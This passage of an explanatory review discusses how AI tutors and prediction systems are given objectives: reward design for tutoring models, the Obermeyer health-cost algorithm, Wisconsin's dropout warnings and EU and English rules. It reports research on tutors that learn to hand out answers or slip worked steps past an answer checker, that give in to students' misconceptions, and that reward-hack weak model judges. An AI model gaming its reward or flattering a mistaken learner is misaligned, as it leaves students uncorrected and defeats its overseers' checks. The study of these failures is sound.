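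$$R = \begin{cases} -15 & \text{if any critical item fails,} \\ \text{sum of the scores} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Without the veto, a reply could lose points for dangerous advice and regain them with a well-phrased question. The veto applied to 8–12% of replies early in training and to fewer than 2% later.

He and colleagues also trained a tutor without the veto. On one set of cases, GPT-4.1 scored this tutor 6.92 out of 10 for medical professionalism and safety, compared with 8.26 for the tutor with the veto. The two tutors' scores for teaching strategy and managing the group were almost the same. Someone who looked only at the teaching scores would not have known that the tutor without the veto was less safe.

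The finished tutor could also correct mistakes. In 300 simulated cases, He and colleagues planted an error in one of four trainees, and that trainee admitted and revised it in the next turn an average of 88.5% of the time. Three medical education experts gave the tutor's dialogues an average of 8.73 out of 10, compared with 8.41 for OpenAI's o3. The 200 medical students who tried the tutor rated it 8.61, compared with 8.42 for o3.

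Nobody tested what those students had learned, though, and student ratings were a poor guide to learning both in Turkey and at the Air Force Academy. The new reward doesn't measure learning either. He and colleagues replaced a bad proxy, the group's final diagnosis, with a model's rating of the teaching, which is only as reliable as that model and its list of criteria.

### Putting a price on the answer

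Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, kept the student's success in the reward and charged the tutor for bad teaching. Their tutor, another small Qwen model, taught maths to a student model from Meta's Llama family. After each conversation, the student attempts the problem several times, and $r_{\text{sol}}$ is the share of attempts that are correct. Model judges decide whether the tutor gave the answer away and whether it was helpful. If every verdict is favourable, $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The reward is

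$$r = r_{\text{sol}} - \lambda\,(1 - r_{\text{ped}}),$$

where $\lambda$ is the penalty for a conversation that the judges reject.

Suppose a student succeeds 90% of the time after hearing the answer and 60% after good hints (these numbers are invented). If $\lambda$ is the penalty for giving the answer, the expected reward is $0.9 - \lambda$ for giving it and 0.6 for hinting, so a tutor that maximises reward will hint when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.3. The table shows what Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured on 500 new problems.

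| Penalty $\lambda$ | Rise in the student's success rate (points) | Conversations in which the tutor gave the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty, training tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave the solution. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of this increase but lowered student success by about 5 points. The figures don't fall smoothly after that, which suggests that differences of a few points between training runs mean little.

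Part of the trade-off that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues describe between student success and good teaching comes from how they measure success. The student model attempts the same problem with the whole conversation in its context, so it can copy an answer that the tutor has stated. Some of the 15-point drop in success between the lowest and highest penalties may be due to less copying. The experiment can't show how much, because the student model's weights never change and it never attempts a new problem. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would be a later test of whether students can transfer what they learned.

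The penalty alone would also be a bad objective, because a tutor can avoid giving answers away by giving very little help. When the reward depended only on the judges' verdicts, the tutor gave the solution in 3.4% of conversations, but the student's success rose by only 7.6 points.

A newer method, *Sherpa* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), removes the tutor's incentive to give away the answer instead of penalising it for doing so. It rewards the tutor only for the student's improvement, and a separate model checks each of the tutor's messages and withholds any that contain the final answer. The tutor then gets a stock complaint and has to try something else. Most of the simulated students also accept only the kind of teaching they prefer, such as a comparison of two approaches or a breakdown into smaller goals, and the tutor has to infer that preference from their complaints.

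After lessons with the trained tutor, the student models solved 69.0% of the problems, compared with 48.6% after lessons with the same model before training. When Xu and colleagues added a penalty for every blocked message, the tutor's average score on a separate teaching benchmark fell from 79.2% to 70.6%, and a larger penalty lowered it to 66.0%. One plausible reason is that a tutor has to try different approaches to find out what a student needs, and the penalty also applied to approaches the student turned down.

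Xu and colleagues' check blocks only the final answer, so worked steps can get through. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues noticed that tutors trained with low penalties sometimes left the student only a sum to finish, such as "2+3=?". Such a message could pass the check because it doesn't state the answer. High-school teachers made 960 comparisons and preferred the trained tutor's reply in 79.6% of those that weren't ties, so the tutor probably doesn't do this all the time. But the teachers judged single replies, and no real student took a test.

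### Why approval rewards agreement

Most language-model tutors start from general assistants, which developers train partly on people's preferences between replies. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) cites research by Sharma and colleagues showing that assistants trained this way can favour a user's beliefs over the truth, a behaviour researchers call sycophancy. People may prefer a reply that agrees with the user if it is convincingly written, and training then rewards that agreement.

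Such ratings can look like a better measure of accuracy than they are. Suppose a person is right about 90 questions out of 100 and always prefers the reply that agrees with them. The reply they prefer is correct on those 90 questions, so their ratings seem to track accuracy well. But a model that learned to agree every time would match all 100 ratings and be wrong on the other ten questions. Those ten matter most for a tutor, because they are where the student needs correcting.

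An agreeable tutor can treat all students alike and still do more harm to the weaker ones. If one group is wrong about 10% of questions and another about 30%, a tutor that agrees with everyone leaves three times as many mistakes uncorrected in the second group. Comparing how often the tutor agrees with each group would miss this 20-percentage-point gap in uncorrected mistakes. Rewarding the tutor for correcting mistakes would help both groups, and the second group more.

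### Tutors under pressure

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, measured how often tutors give in to mistaken students. They wrote 360 sets of short dialogues across six subjects, including physics, economics and biology. In each, the student states a misconception, the tutor replies, and the student pushes back. Some students cite an authority, such as a teacher or their notes. Others ask not to be made to feel wrong, or use advanced terminology to make the mistake sound plausible.

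GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way in 14.1% of 4,529 replies. According to a summary by the researchers' university (TUM, *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage*, 2026), GPT-5.2 gave way more often to authority and emotion, while Claude was more vulnerable to a misleading change of context, such as the use of advanced terms. A model could also work out the correct explanation and still back away from it when the student objected.

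The true rate is probably higher than 14.1%. Two model judges scored the replies and disagreed on 11.7% of them. People checked 98 replies that both judges had passed and found the tutor had given way in 10. If the same share of all the replies that both judges passed were failures, the overall rate would be above 20%, though 98 replies are too few for a precise estimate.

*Your Students Don’t Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) analysed 12,650 messages from four real courses and found that students mainly used tutors to extract answers. When teachers had built the tool into the course, students pasted in assignment questions word for word.

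A tutor that refuses one such request may grant the fifth. In *SAFETUTORS*, Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on maths, physics and chemistry, with 3,135 single questions and 2,820 conversations of five to eight turns. They sorted possible harms into 11 dimensions, from factual errors to loss of motivation. They define harm broadly. If a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x is 2, a tutor that answers "No, x = 5" and shows the working counts as unsafe, because the student has nothing left to do.

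The most quoted result is for one dimension, the "pedagogical relationship", which covers excessive trust in the AI, dependence on it and emotional attachment. The average rate of harm there was 17.7% for single questions and 77.8% for conversations. Much of this increase may come from what the dimension measures, since a tutor has little chance to make a student dependent in one reply. Across all dimensions, the average for the ten models with downloadable weights rose by only 6 to 11 points, depending on the subject. The rate of misleading or invented information fell from 60.5% to 11.9%.

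The results for the eleventh model, GPT-5-mini, are more worrying. It looked by far the safest on single questions, with an average harm rate of about 34% across dimensions and subjects, but in conversations its average was about 76%, in the same range as the others. A school that tested only single replies would have chosen it for an advantage that disappeared in conversations.

A larger model was not reliably safer. On single questions, the largest of four related Qwen models had a lower harm rate than the smallest in 17 of the 33 combinations of subject and dimension, a higher rate in 14 and the same rate in two.

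None of these percentages describes an ordinary lesson, because Hazra and colleagues wrote every question to invite a particular harm, and their simulated students pushed harder with each turn. The conversations also used different questions from the single-turn test, so comparing the two doesn't show how the same lesson changes as it gets longer. Three language models decided by majority vote which replies were harmful.

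### Can models recognise good teaching?

Language models score the tutors in almost all of this research, and in several cases they also supply the reward. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) tested whether models can recognise effective teaching. They gave 16 models transcripts of primary-school maths lessons and asked for ratings on seven dimensions, such as how well the teacher managed behaviour or dealt with students' errors. The lessons came from an American study of about 350 fourth- and fifth-grade teachers, which had estimated how much each teacher's students learned over the year. Trained experts had already rated videos of the same lessons.

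Hardy and Kim compared rankings instead of raw scores, because one judge may be stricter than another and still put the lessons in the same order. Their measure, Kendall's tau, takes every possible pair of lessons and checks whether two judges agree on which is better. If there are no ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Four lessons make six pairs. If two judges order five of the pairs the same way and one differently, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. The same calculation can compare a model's ratings with the students' learning gains.

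The models' ratings correlated more with each other than with the experts' ratings. Each model's scores on different dimensions also correlated more strongly than the experts' did, as if they all reflected one general impression of the lesson. Hardy and Kim suggest that the models share this impression because they were trained on similar internet text, which contains almost no real primary-school lessons.

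Models that ranked lessons more like the experts were no better at identifying the lessons of teachers whose students learned more, and their rankings often had a more negative relationship with learning gains. A few smaller or older models matched learning gains slightly better, apparently because they did not follow the rating instructions and their ratings depended on superficial features of the transcript that happened to go with higher gains. Models with extra reasoning were no better at matching either the experts' rankings or learning gains.

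Using several models as judges does not necessarily cancel out their mistakes. Hardy and Kim tried giving more weight to models that did well on tests of teaching knowledge, and also counting only lessons on which three models agreed. Both methods often made the scores match learning less closely.

A majority vote can amplify judges' common tendency to be right or wrong. If three judges each order 70% of pairs correctly and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 78% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, which corresponds to a negative tau, a majority of three independent judges is right 35% of the time. When all three of these judges agree, they are right only 23% of the time.

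Choosing a different model or prompt would not reliably fix the mismatch with learning. Hardy and Kim attribute only 15% of it to those choices. Much of the rest depended on the particular lesson, so a change that helped with one transcript could hurt with another.

### How far to trust the learning gains

These findings depend on value-added measures, which compare how much a teacher's students improved in a year with the improvement expected of similar students. Hardy and Kim call these measures the gold standard for this purpose, but also imperfect and highly variable. A class may do unusually well or badly for reasons that the statistics don't capture.

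The measure covers a teacher's whole year, while a model rates only part of one lesson, and even a perfect judge couldn't predict the year's results from that. This noise should mostly pull tau towards zero, so it can explain a weak relationship between ratings and learning better than it can explain a consistently negative one.

The experts watched the videos, while the models worked from transcripts, which don't show a child looking lost or a teacher pointing at the board. This missing information may explain some of the models' disagreement with the experts, but not why the models agreed so much with each other about different aspects of teaching.

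Value-added measures are a proxy for lasting knowledge, and at the Air Force Academy, professors' current results poorly predicted how their students did later. If the same is true in primary schools, a model's scores could differ from one year's gains and still accurately reflect what students will remember. Hardy and Kim's data don't rule this out, but they give no reason to expect it.

Finally, human teachers taught the lessons to whole classes. A model might be better at judging a written one-to-one conversation, where the transcript contains everything that happened, but researchers would need to check its ratings against what students learned before assuming so.

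### When the ratings become the reward

A judge whose scores correlate only weakly with learning may be harmless in a yearly report, but it is much riskier as a reward, because training searches for whatever the judge scores highest. A proxy gain of 1 requires a departure of at least 1 from current teaching. For that gain, the formula by Liu, Sun and Zheng guarantees some real improvement for departures up to about 2.8 when the correlation is 0.8, but only up to 1.01 when it is 0.1. It guarantees no improvement when the correlation is negative.

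Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, observed this in answers to medical and scientific questions. A model judge determined the reward by checking each answer against a list of criteria. Three stronger models then checked the same answers. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the stronger models' scores levelled off. During the medical training, the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% early on to 65% by the end. Typically, the judge had accepted an answer that met only half of a requirement or was merely on the right topic.

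With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. But the list of criteria still left things out. Judges using the list preferred the trained model's answers, while judges comparing overall quality preferred the original model's. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. He and colleagues' tutor learned from the same kind of reward, although the answers in this study were not lessons and the stronger models can make mistakes. The criteria for that tutor include open questions and careful analysis of each trainee. A tutor that met every criterion would get the same reward even if its trainees still couldn't diagnose the next patient.

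This evidence counts against some uses of model judges more than others. Checking whether a message contains a known answer is a narrow task, and a developer can test the checker on examples where the truth is clear. Deciding which of two lessons taught more is the kind of judgement that Hardy and Kim found unreliable. A developer could therefore use models to block answers and flag dangerous advice, and base the rest of the reward on how students later perform without the tutor. Measuring that performance with real students would take far too long to do for every practice conversation, but a few hundred would be enough for a first check of whether students learn more from the conversations the judge prefers.

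## Prediction systems in which a wrong target and group bias occur together

Software that predicts who needs help can be built to predict the wrong thing, just as a model that judges lessons can reward a tutor for the wrong thing. In two well-studied cases, neither involving an AI tutor, a badly chosen target occurred alongside unequal treatment of racial groups. One system chose American patients for extra medical care, and the other warned Wisconsin schools about students who might not graduate.

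### Predicting costs instead of illness

Many American hospitals run care management programmes, which give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to help decide who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used product with the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The software gave every patient a risk score. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

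The software was supposed to find patients with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost in the following year. It did this about equally well for Black and white patients, without using race as an input. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care that year cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who compared predicted costs with actual costs would have found almost no racial bias.

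However, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same risk score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. This is because American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, $1,801 a year less for the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that the causes include distrust of the health system, discrimination by doctors, and poverty, which makes it harder to get to a clinic.

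Suppose, with invented numbers, that each condition leads to $2,000 of treatment for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient. A white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five will each cost $8,000 to treat. Software that predicts costs perfectly gives them the same score, so the Black patient has to be sicker to get the same help. More data can't fix this, because the prediction is already right. An earlier conference abstract, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), identifies the root cause as "the algorithm's objective function itself".

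To see how much the target mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the same patients, changing only what each model predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| What the model predicted | Black patients among those chosen | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
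| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those chosen. The chosen patients were also sicker, and the change in racial mix explains little of that increase. Patients in the study had about 1.3 active conditions on average, so the last column implies an average of roughly 4.5 among patients chosen by cost and 6.3 among those chosen by illness. If Black patients in the top 3% had one more condition each than white patients, as they did at the cut-off, giving them another 12.6% of the places would raise the average by only 0.13. Nearly all of the increase must therefore come from choosing sicker patients within racial groups. A hospital that reserved more places for Black patients but still ranked patients by cost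 would have missed most of this improvement.

Doctors did little to correct for the wrong target. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random, and 26.9% if those with the worst predicted health at each score level had been chosen.

The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active conditions than white patients. With the same inputs and training method, changing the target to an index that combined health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

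### False alarms in Wisconsin

The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* describes software meant to help schools step in before students drop out or fall behind. The state launched it in 2012. The software used more than 40 pieces of information, including test scores, attendance, race and family income, to estimate each middle-school student's chance of graduating from high school on time. It then labelled the student as low, moderate or high risk.

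In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), students from Wisconsin write that the predictions were wrong nearly three-quarters of the time, and significantly more often for Black and Hispanic students than for white students. The three-quarters figure can only apply to the system's warnings. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that about 97% of students labelled low risk graduated on time, as predicted, but so did 83% of those labelled moderate risk and just under 70% of those labelled high risk. When the moderate- and high-risk groups are combined, roughly three-quarters of the students the system warned about graduated on time. Some of those warnings may not have been mistakes, because a student who graduates thanks to help prompted by a warning also counts as a false alarm.

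Perdomo and colleagues found a bias that seems to run in the opposite direction. Among students who actually had an 80% chance of graduating on time, the system predicted a chance of about 35% for white students and about 60% for non-white students. A school that started with the students at highest predicted risk would have reached these white students first.

Both findings can be true at once, as an invented example shows.

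| | Non-white students | White students |
|---|---|---|
| Number of students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Graduate on time | 800 | 940 |
| Receive a warning | 250 | 60 |
| Receive a warning but graduate on time | 165 | 45 |
| False alarms as a share of warnings | 66% | 75% |
| False alarms as a share of graduates | 21% | 5% |

A non-white student who will graduate is about four times as likely as a white one to get a false alarm. Yet the warnings for non-white students are more reliable, because the system warns them only at a higher real risk. Warning fewer non-white students would narrow the gap in the last row but widen the one in the row above.

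Non-white students are getting too few warnings if a warning brings useful help, but too many if it mostly discourages them, so the right correction depends on which effect it has. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) reports that students found the high-risk label stigmatising and that teachers had received little training in how the system made its predictions.

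Perdomo and colleagues estimated the effect of the high-risk label by comparing students just above and just below its cut-off. Students whose scores are within a point of the cut-off are otherwise very similar, so a difference in their graduation rates should come from the label. Changing the label from moderate to high risk raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.0 to 11.6). The Markup, working from an early version of the study, had reported that the system had no effect on these students. The published confidence interval includes no effect, but also a large one. A rise of 4.8 points is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th.

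In October 2023, the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction paused the system to look for tools that better met schools' needs. The pause ended the false alarms, but also any help the accurate warnings had provided.

### Who will drop out and who would benefit from help

Even a perfectly accurate dropout prediction would leave out something a school needs to know. If the goal is to get as many students as possible to graduate, the school should help the students whose chances it can improve most:

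$$\text{benefit} = P(\text{graduates with help}) - P(\text{graduates without help}).$$

The Wisconsin system estimated a student's chance of graduating, which is closer to their chance without extra help than to how much help would raise it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a school has 100 places in a tutoring programme. Tutoring would raise some students' chance of graduating from 40% to 42%, and others' from 70% to 85%. Choosing the students at highest risk would give the places to the first group and produce two more graduates, while giving them to the second group would produce 15.

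Equalising error rates wouldn't close this gap. If every racial group contained the same mix of students and the system predicted equally well for all of them, the error rates would already be equal, but each group would still get two extra graduates per 100 places instead of 15. To do better, the school would have to estimate the benefit of tutoring, for example by offering it to a random selection of students at each level of risk and comparing their graduation rate with that of the other students at that level.

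In real schools, how often the students most at risk differ from those who would benefit most depends on the kind of help. *Actionable Insights from Observational Data* (2026) estimates the effects of advanced classes on American school students. Those with very low previous scores in English gained little or nothing, and those near or slightly above average gained most. Benefit clearly didn't follow need here, but advanced classes aren't designed for struggling students, and the students weren't randomly assigned to them.

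Schools can combine prediction with useful help for students at risk. *Stabilising Learner Trajectories* (2025) cites a large randomised trial in which university staff contacted students with a 31–40% predicted chance of completing, and significantly more of them stayed enrolled. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where an advising programme that used student data raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. These trials don't show that the students at highest risk benefited most. Testing that would require giving the same help to students at different levels of risk.

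*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026) models how students' response to advising may depend on their academic standing. It also notes that a risk score may not capture everything that determines this response.

Perdomo and colleagues assume that any available help works equally well for everyone who isn't already very likely to graduate. If so, precise individual predictions add little. They trained one model on all the available information and another only on facts about students' schools and districts, then looked at the 11% of students each model considered most at risk. About 61% of the students chosen by the first model graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen by the second. Under their assumption, help that raised each student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points would produce the same number of extra graduates with either model, about 360 a year in a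 state with 65,000 students per grade.

Choosing students by school would be simpler, and the state could also use it to direct money towards smaller classes or better buildings. But it would overlook struggling students in successful schools. The students chosen this way had better attendance and test scores, so Perdomo and colleagues suggest they might respond better to help. If they do, the less accurate model would produce more graduates.

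The health-care software relied on a similar assumption. Obermeyer and colleagues write that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Chronic conditions are a better target than costs but are still a proxy for benefit, because some very ill patients may gain little from another appointment.

A school could also decide to give priority to the worst-off students and help those at greatest risk, even if others would gain more. Risk would then be close to the right target. Whether to select students by need or by benefit depends on what the programme is for, which can't be determined by making predictions more accurate.

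### Fairness research already examines targets

Some fairness scholars would say that objective misspecification is not a separate fault from group bias. One reason to agree is that researchers who study racial bias found the wrong target in the health-care software.

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, argue that the fairness of a project often depends as much on how people formulate the problem as on the resulting model. They observed a company's data science team for six months and found that staff kept renegotiating what a model should predict, rarely with explicit attention to values. Obermeyer and colleagues cite this work when they discuss the choice to predict costs. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) includes problem formulation among the stages at which unfairness can enter. In its example of choosing taxpayers to audit, predicting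 how much tax someone has misreported selects very different people from predicting whether the amount exceeds a threshold.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, go further by importing a set of tests from the social sciences. A construct is something that people can't observe directly, such as health or learning, and a measure of it has construct validity if it really captures that thing. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) summarises their seven kinds of validity, and several of these would have exposed the problem with the practice scores in the Turkish GPT-4 experiment:

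- Face validity is whether a measure looks plausible. Practice scores pass this test, which helps to explain why people use them.
- Convergent validity is whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Practice scores failed, because GPT Base raised them while lowering exam scores.
- Discriminant validity depends on what else the measure captures, which in this case included answers that students had copied.
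- Consequential validity concerns the effects of using the measure. Grading the practice may have encouraged students to copy.

None of these tests requires comparing groups. A fairness researcher who applied them to GPT Base could have found the harm even if it had affected every group equally. This is good evidence that fairness research already has tools for finding a wrong objective.

### When there is no gap to find

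Fairness researchers examine targets mainly to explain differences between groups, so they have little reason to examine a target that harms everyone equally. Kizilcec and Lee write that any notion of fairness is "inherently based in social comparison". *Problem Learning* (2021) observes that fairness research has mostly studied models and their results, and much less often whether the problem itself is fair. Even its own examples of unfair problems benefit some people while ignoring or sacrificing others.

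Comparing groups can fail to reveal a wrong target when the target is equally wrong for every group. In the health-care example, suppose that hospitals spent the same on equally ill patients of every race, but that the same proportion of each group avoided doctors. Cost would still be a bad target, because a very ill person who avoided doctors would have low costs and a low score. Changing the target would direct help to sicker patients. But Black and white patients with the same score would be equally ill on average, so the comparison that Obermeyer and colleagues used to discover the wrong target would show no difference.

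The encouragement tutor in the earlier two-group example is a purer case, because it teaches nobody, so there isn't even an overlooked minority.

The objection is right about the scope of fairness research, but the distinction still matters for an audit because someone has to ask for the target to be checked. An auditor who follows Jacobs and Wallach would check it directly, while one who calculates only parity measures would approve the encouragement tutor and might even accept a repair that levels down.

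### Equal losses and unequal consequences

However, students who lose the same amount of learning may not suffer equally, because some can get help elsewhere.

Suppose a good tutor raises every student's mastery by 0.5 and a bad tutor doesn't raise it at all. Half the students also have parents or private teachers who add 0.4, and a student needs 0.4 to pass the course. With the good tutor, students with outside help reach 0.9 and the rest reach 0.5, so everyone passes. With the bad tutor, the two groups reach 0.4 and 0, so only students with outside help pass. Every student loses 0.5 by having the bad tutor, so a comparison of how much each group gained from the tutor would show no gap, even though their pass rates differ by 100 percentage points.

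A fairness researcher would therefore have a reason to object to the bad tutor, if they compared the right outcome. How often this happens is uncertain. In Turkey, private tutoring made no significant difference to GPT Base's effect on exam scores, but the exam came too soon after practice for outside help to make up for much.

The gap in pass rates also isn't enough to determine how to fix the problem. Extra tuition for students without outside help would close the gap, but giving the AI tutor a better objective would restore what all the students had lost.

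People can also object to having no say in what a system is for, even if it treats everyone equally badly. The students who wrote about Wisconsin's system learned of it only when a reporter contacted them. *Beyond "Fairness"* (2021) argues that dropout prediction reproduces structural injustice however accurate it is, partly because it continues a history of stigmatising the students it labels. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) warns that the people who define a problem may lack the experience needed to understand its causes. It proposes that they build causal models with policy makers and the groups most vulnerable to unfair results.

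Involving students would probably have helped in Wisconsin, where they could have explained what a high-risk label felt like and what support they needed. But participation doesn't guarantee a good objective, because students often misjudge which methods teach them most. Students have a strong claim to help decide what a tutor should achieve, though tests are needed to show which measure tracks that goal.

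### One reward for different classrooms

People in different places may also want different things from a tutor. *Universal Alignment Fails in Global Classrooms* (2026) argues that many educational AI systems carry the assumptions of Western, rich and democratic countries into classrooms elsewhere. Training on people's preferences between replies can reduce reasonable disagreements about teaching, privacy and language to a single reward. The paper links harms such as neglect of local languages and unsuitable teaching methods to technical failures that include reward misspecification. A fairness audit might record these harms as unequal service, but the paper treats them as a problem of objectives.

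Suppose 60% of the people who rate a tutor's replies want it to teach in English and 40% want it to teach in the local language. A tutor that learns one preference for everyone will use English. It may predict the average rating perfectly but still serve the second group badly. More ratings from the same mixture of people would only reinforce the majority's preference. Collecting more ratings from the second group could make the tutor switch to the local language, but it would then serve the first group badly. The solution is to let the objective vary between classrooms.

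Local control of objectives suits some disagreements better than others. A community can reasonably decide that children should learn in their own language, or that software shouldn't record their faces during exams, but whether students remember more after solving problems in mixed order is a factual question. Local control could also let a school or government choose an objective that harms some of its own students, for example by preparing girls for less demanding work than boys. *Universal Alignment Fails in Global Classrooms* therefore proposes a minimum set of rights that applies everywhere, objectives that communities can adjust within those rights, and local checks on the results.

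## What European Union law and British standards ask of educational AI

The European Union and England both have minimum rules for AI in schools. The EU's AI Act is a law with large fines, while England's product safety standards are guidance from the Department for Education. A tutor that maximised engagement and treated every group of students alike would clearly breach the English guidance but could probably comply with the EU law. Neither requires its developer to prove that students learn.

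### Which tutors count as high-risk

The AI Act reserves many of its strictest duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems* reproduces the current list, which contains four uses in education:

- deciding who gets into a school or college, or assigning people to one;
- evaluating learning outcomes, "including when those outcomes are used to steer the learning process";
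- assessing what level of education someone will receive or be able to access;
- detecting cheating during tests.

A tutor that only estimates mastery and chooses the next exercise is probably not high-risk, although it seems to match the words about steering. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret those words narrowly. Under the guidelines, a system is high-risk only if it does summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, rather than formative evaluation, which helps a student improve along the way. They specifically exclude programs that adjust the difficulty of the material and tutors that give personal feedback.

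This could still change. According to the *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, the European Commission was collecting comments on the draft until 23 July 2026. Courts wouldn't have to follow even a final version. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the law. It lists personalising later lessons as one purpose of evaluating learning outcomes, but excludes tutors that do this.

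A small change in how a school uses a tutor can make it high-risk. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* page gives the example of a learning assistant that reports on each student at the end of every unit. It is high-risk if teachers use the reports when deciding final grades. A program that determines whether a student belongs in the beginner or the advanced class is also high-risk. A language app that people use by choice is not high-risk unless it leads to a recognised qualification.

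Developers can claim an exemption for a listed system that poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people. A tutor that keeps a record of each student's mastery presumably does. Profiling doesn't make a system high-risk if the system's use isn't on the list.

None of this depends on the tutor's objective. A tutor trained to lengthen sessions would be classified the same way as one trained to raise scores on a delayed test, if schools used both in the same way.

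### Bias in the data and risks to students

Under the current text in the European Commission's *Article 10*, developers of high-risk systems will have to use data that is relevant and "sufficiently representative". They will also have to examine it for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's output influences its later input. This happens when a tutor learns from students' answers to exercises it chose.

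One clause goes beyond comparing groups and covers developers' assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". A developer who treated correct practice answers as a sign of lasting knowledge would have to state that assumption, and an auditor could then apply Jacobs and Wallach's tests of validity to it. The article also covers "relevant design choices", which is broad enough to include the objective, but it doesn't require anyone to show that the objective fits the tutor's purpose.

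The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. These risks don't have to involve differences between groups. Developers must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18, and test the system against measures they defined in advance that are "appropriate to the intended purpose".

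Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated 8 July, amended the Act. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Systems already on the market get a grace period, and the amendment clarifies its scope, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties were postponed partly because the technical standards that developers could use to show compliance are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published.

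Tutors outside the high-risk class have neither duty. A new clause lets their developers process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias. But according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, this "does not create any obligation" to look for bias.

### The ban on manipulation

The Act also prohibits some practices, whether or not a system is high-risk, and most of these bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

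Two of the bans could affect a tutor that maximises engagement. One covers manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make informed decisions. The other covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social and economic situation. Both apply only if the system distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* point out that a system may learn to manipulate people by deceiving them, even if nobody intends it, because deception improves its performance at its task. In one of their examples, a game analyses each child's behaviour and gives unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive play. The possible harms include poor results at school.

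However, the guidelines state that the ban doesn't affect learning apps in general, and that regulators should interpret the prohibitions narrowly. The guidelines define significant harm in terms of people's physical and psychological health and their financial and economic interests. A term of wasted maths lessons would be hard to fit into that definition.

The Act separately bans AI systems that infer emotions in educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. This would stop a school's AI tutor from watching students' faces for signs of boredom.

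### What the English standards expect

The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) is the latest version of the English standards. The update of 19 January 2026 added sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. The standards cover only generative AI, so they would not apply to a program like Atkinson's vocabulary lessons.

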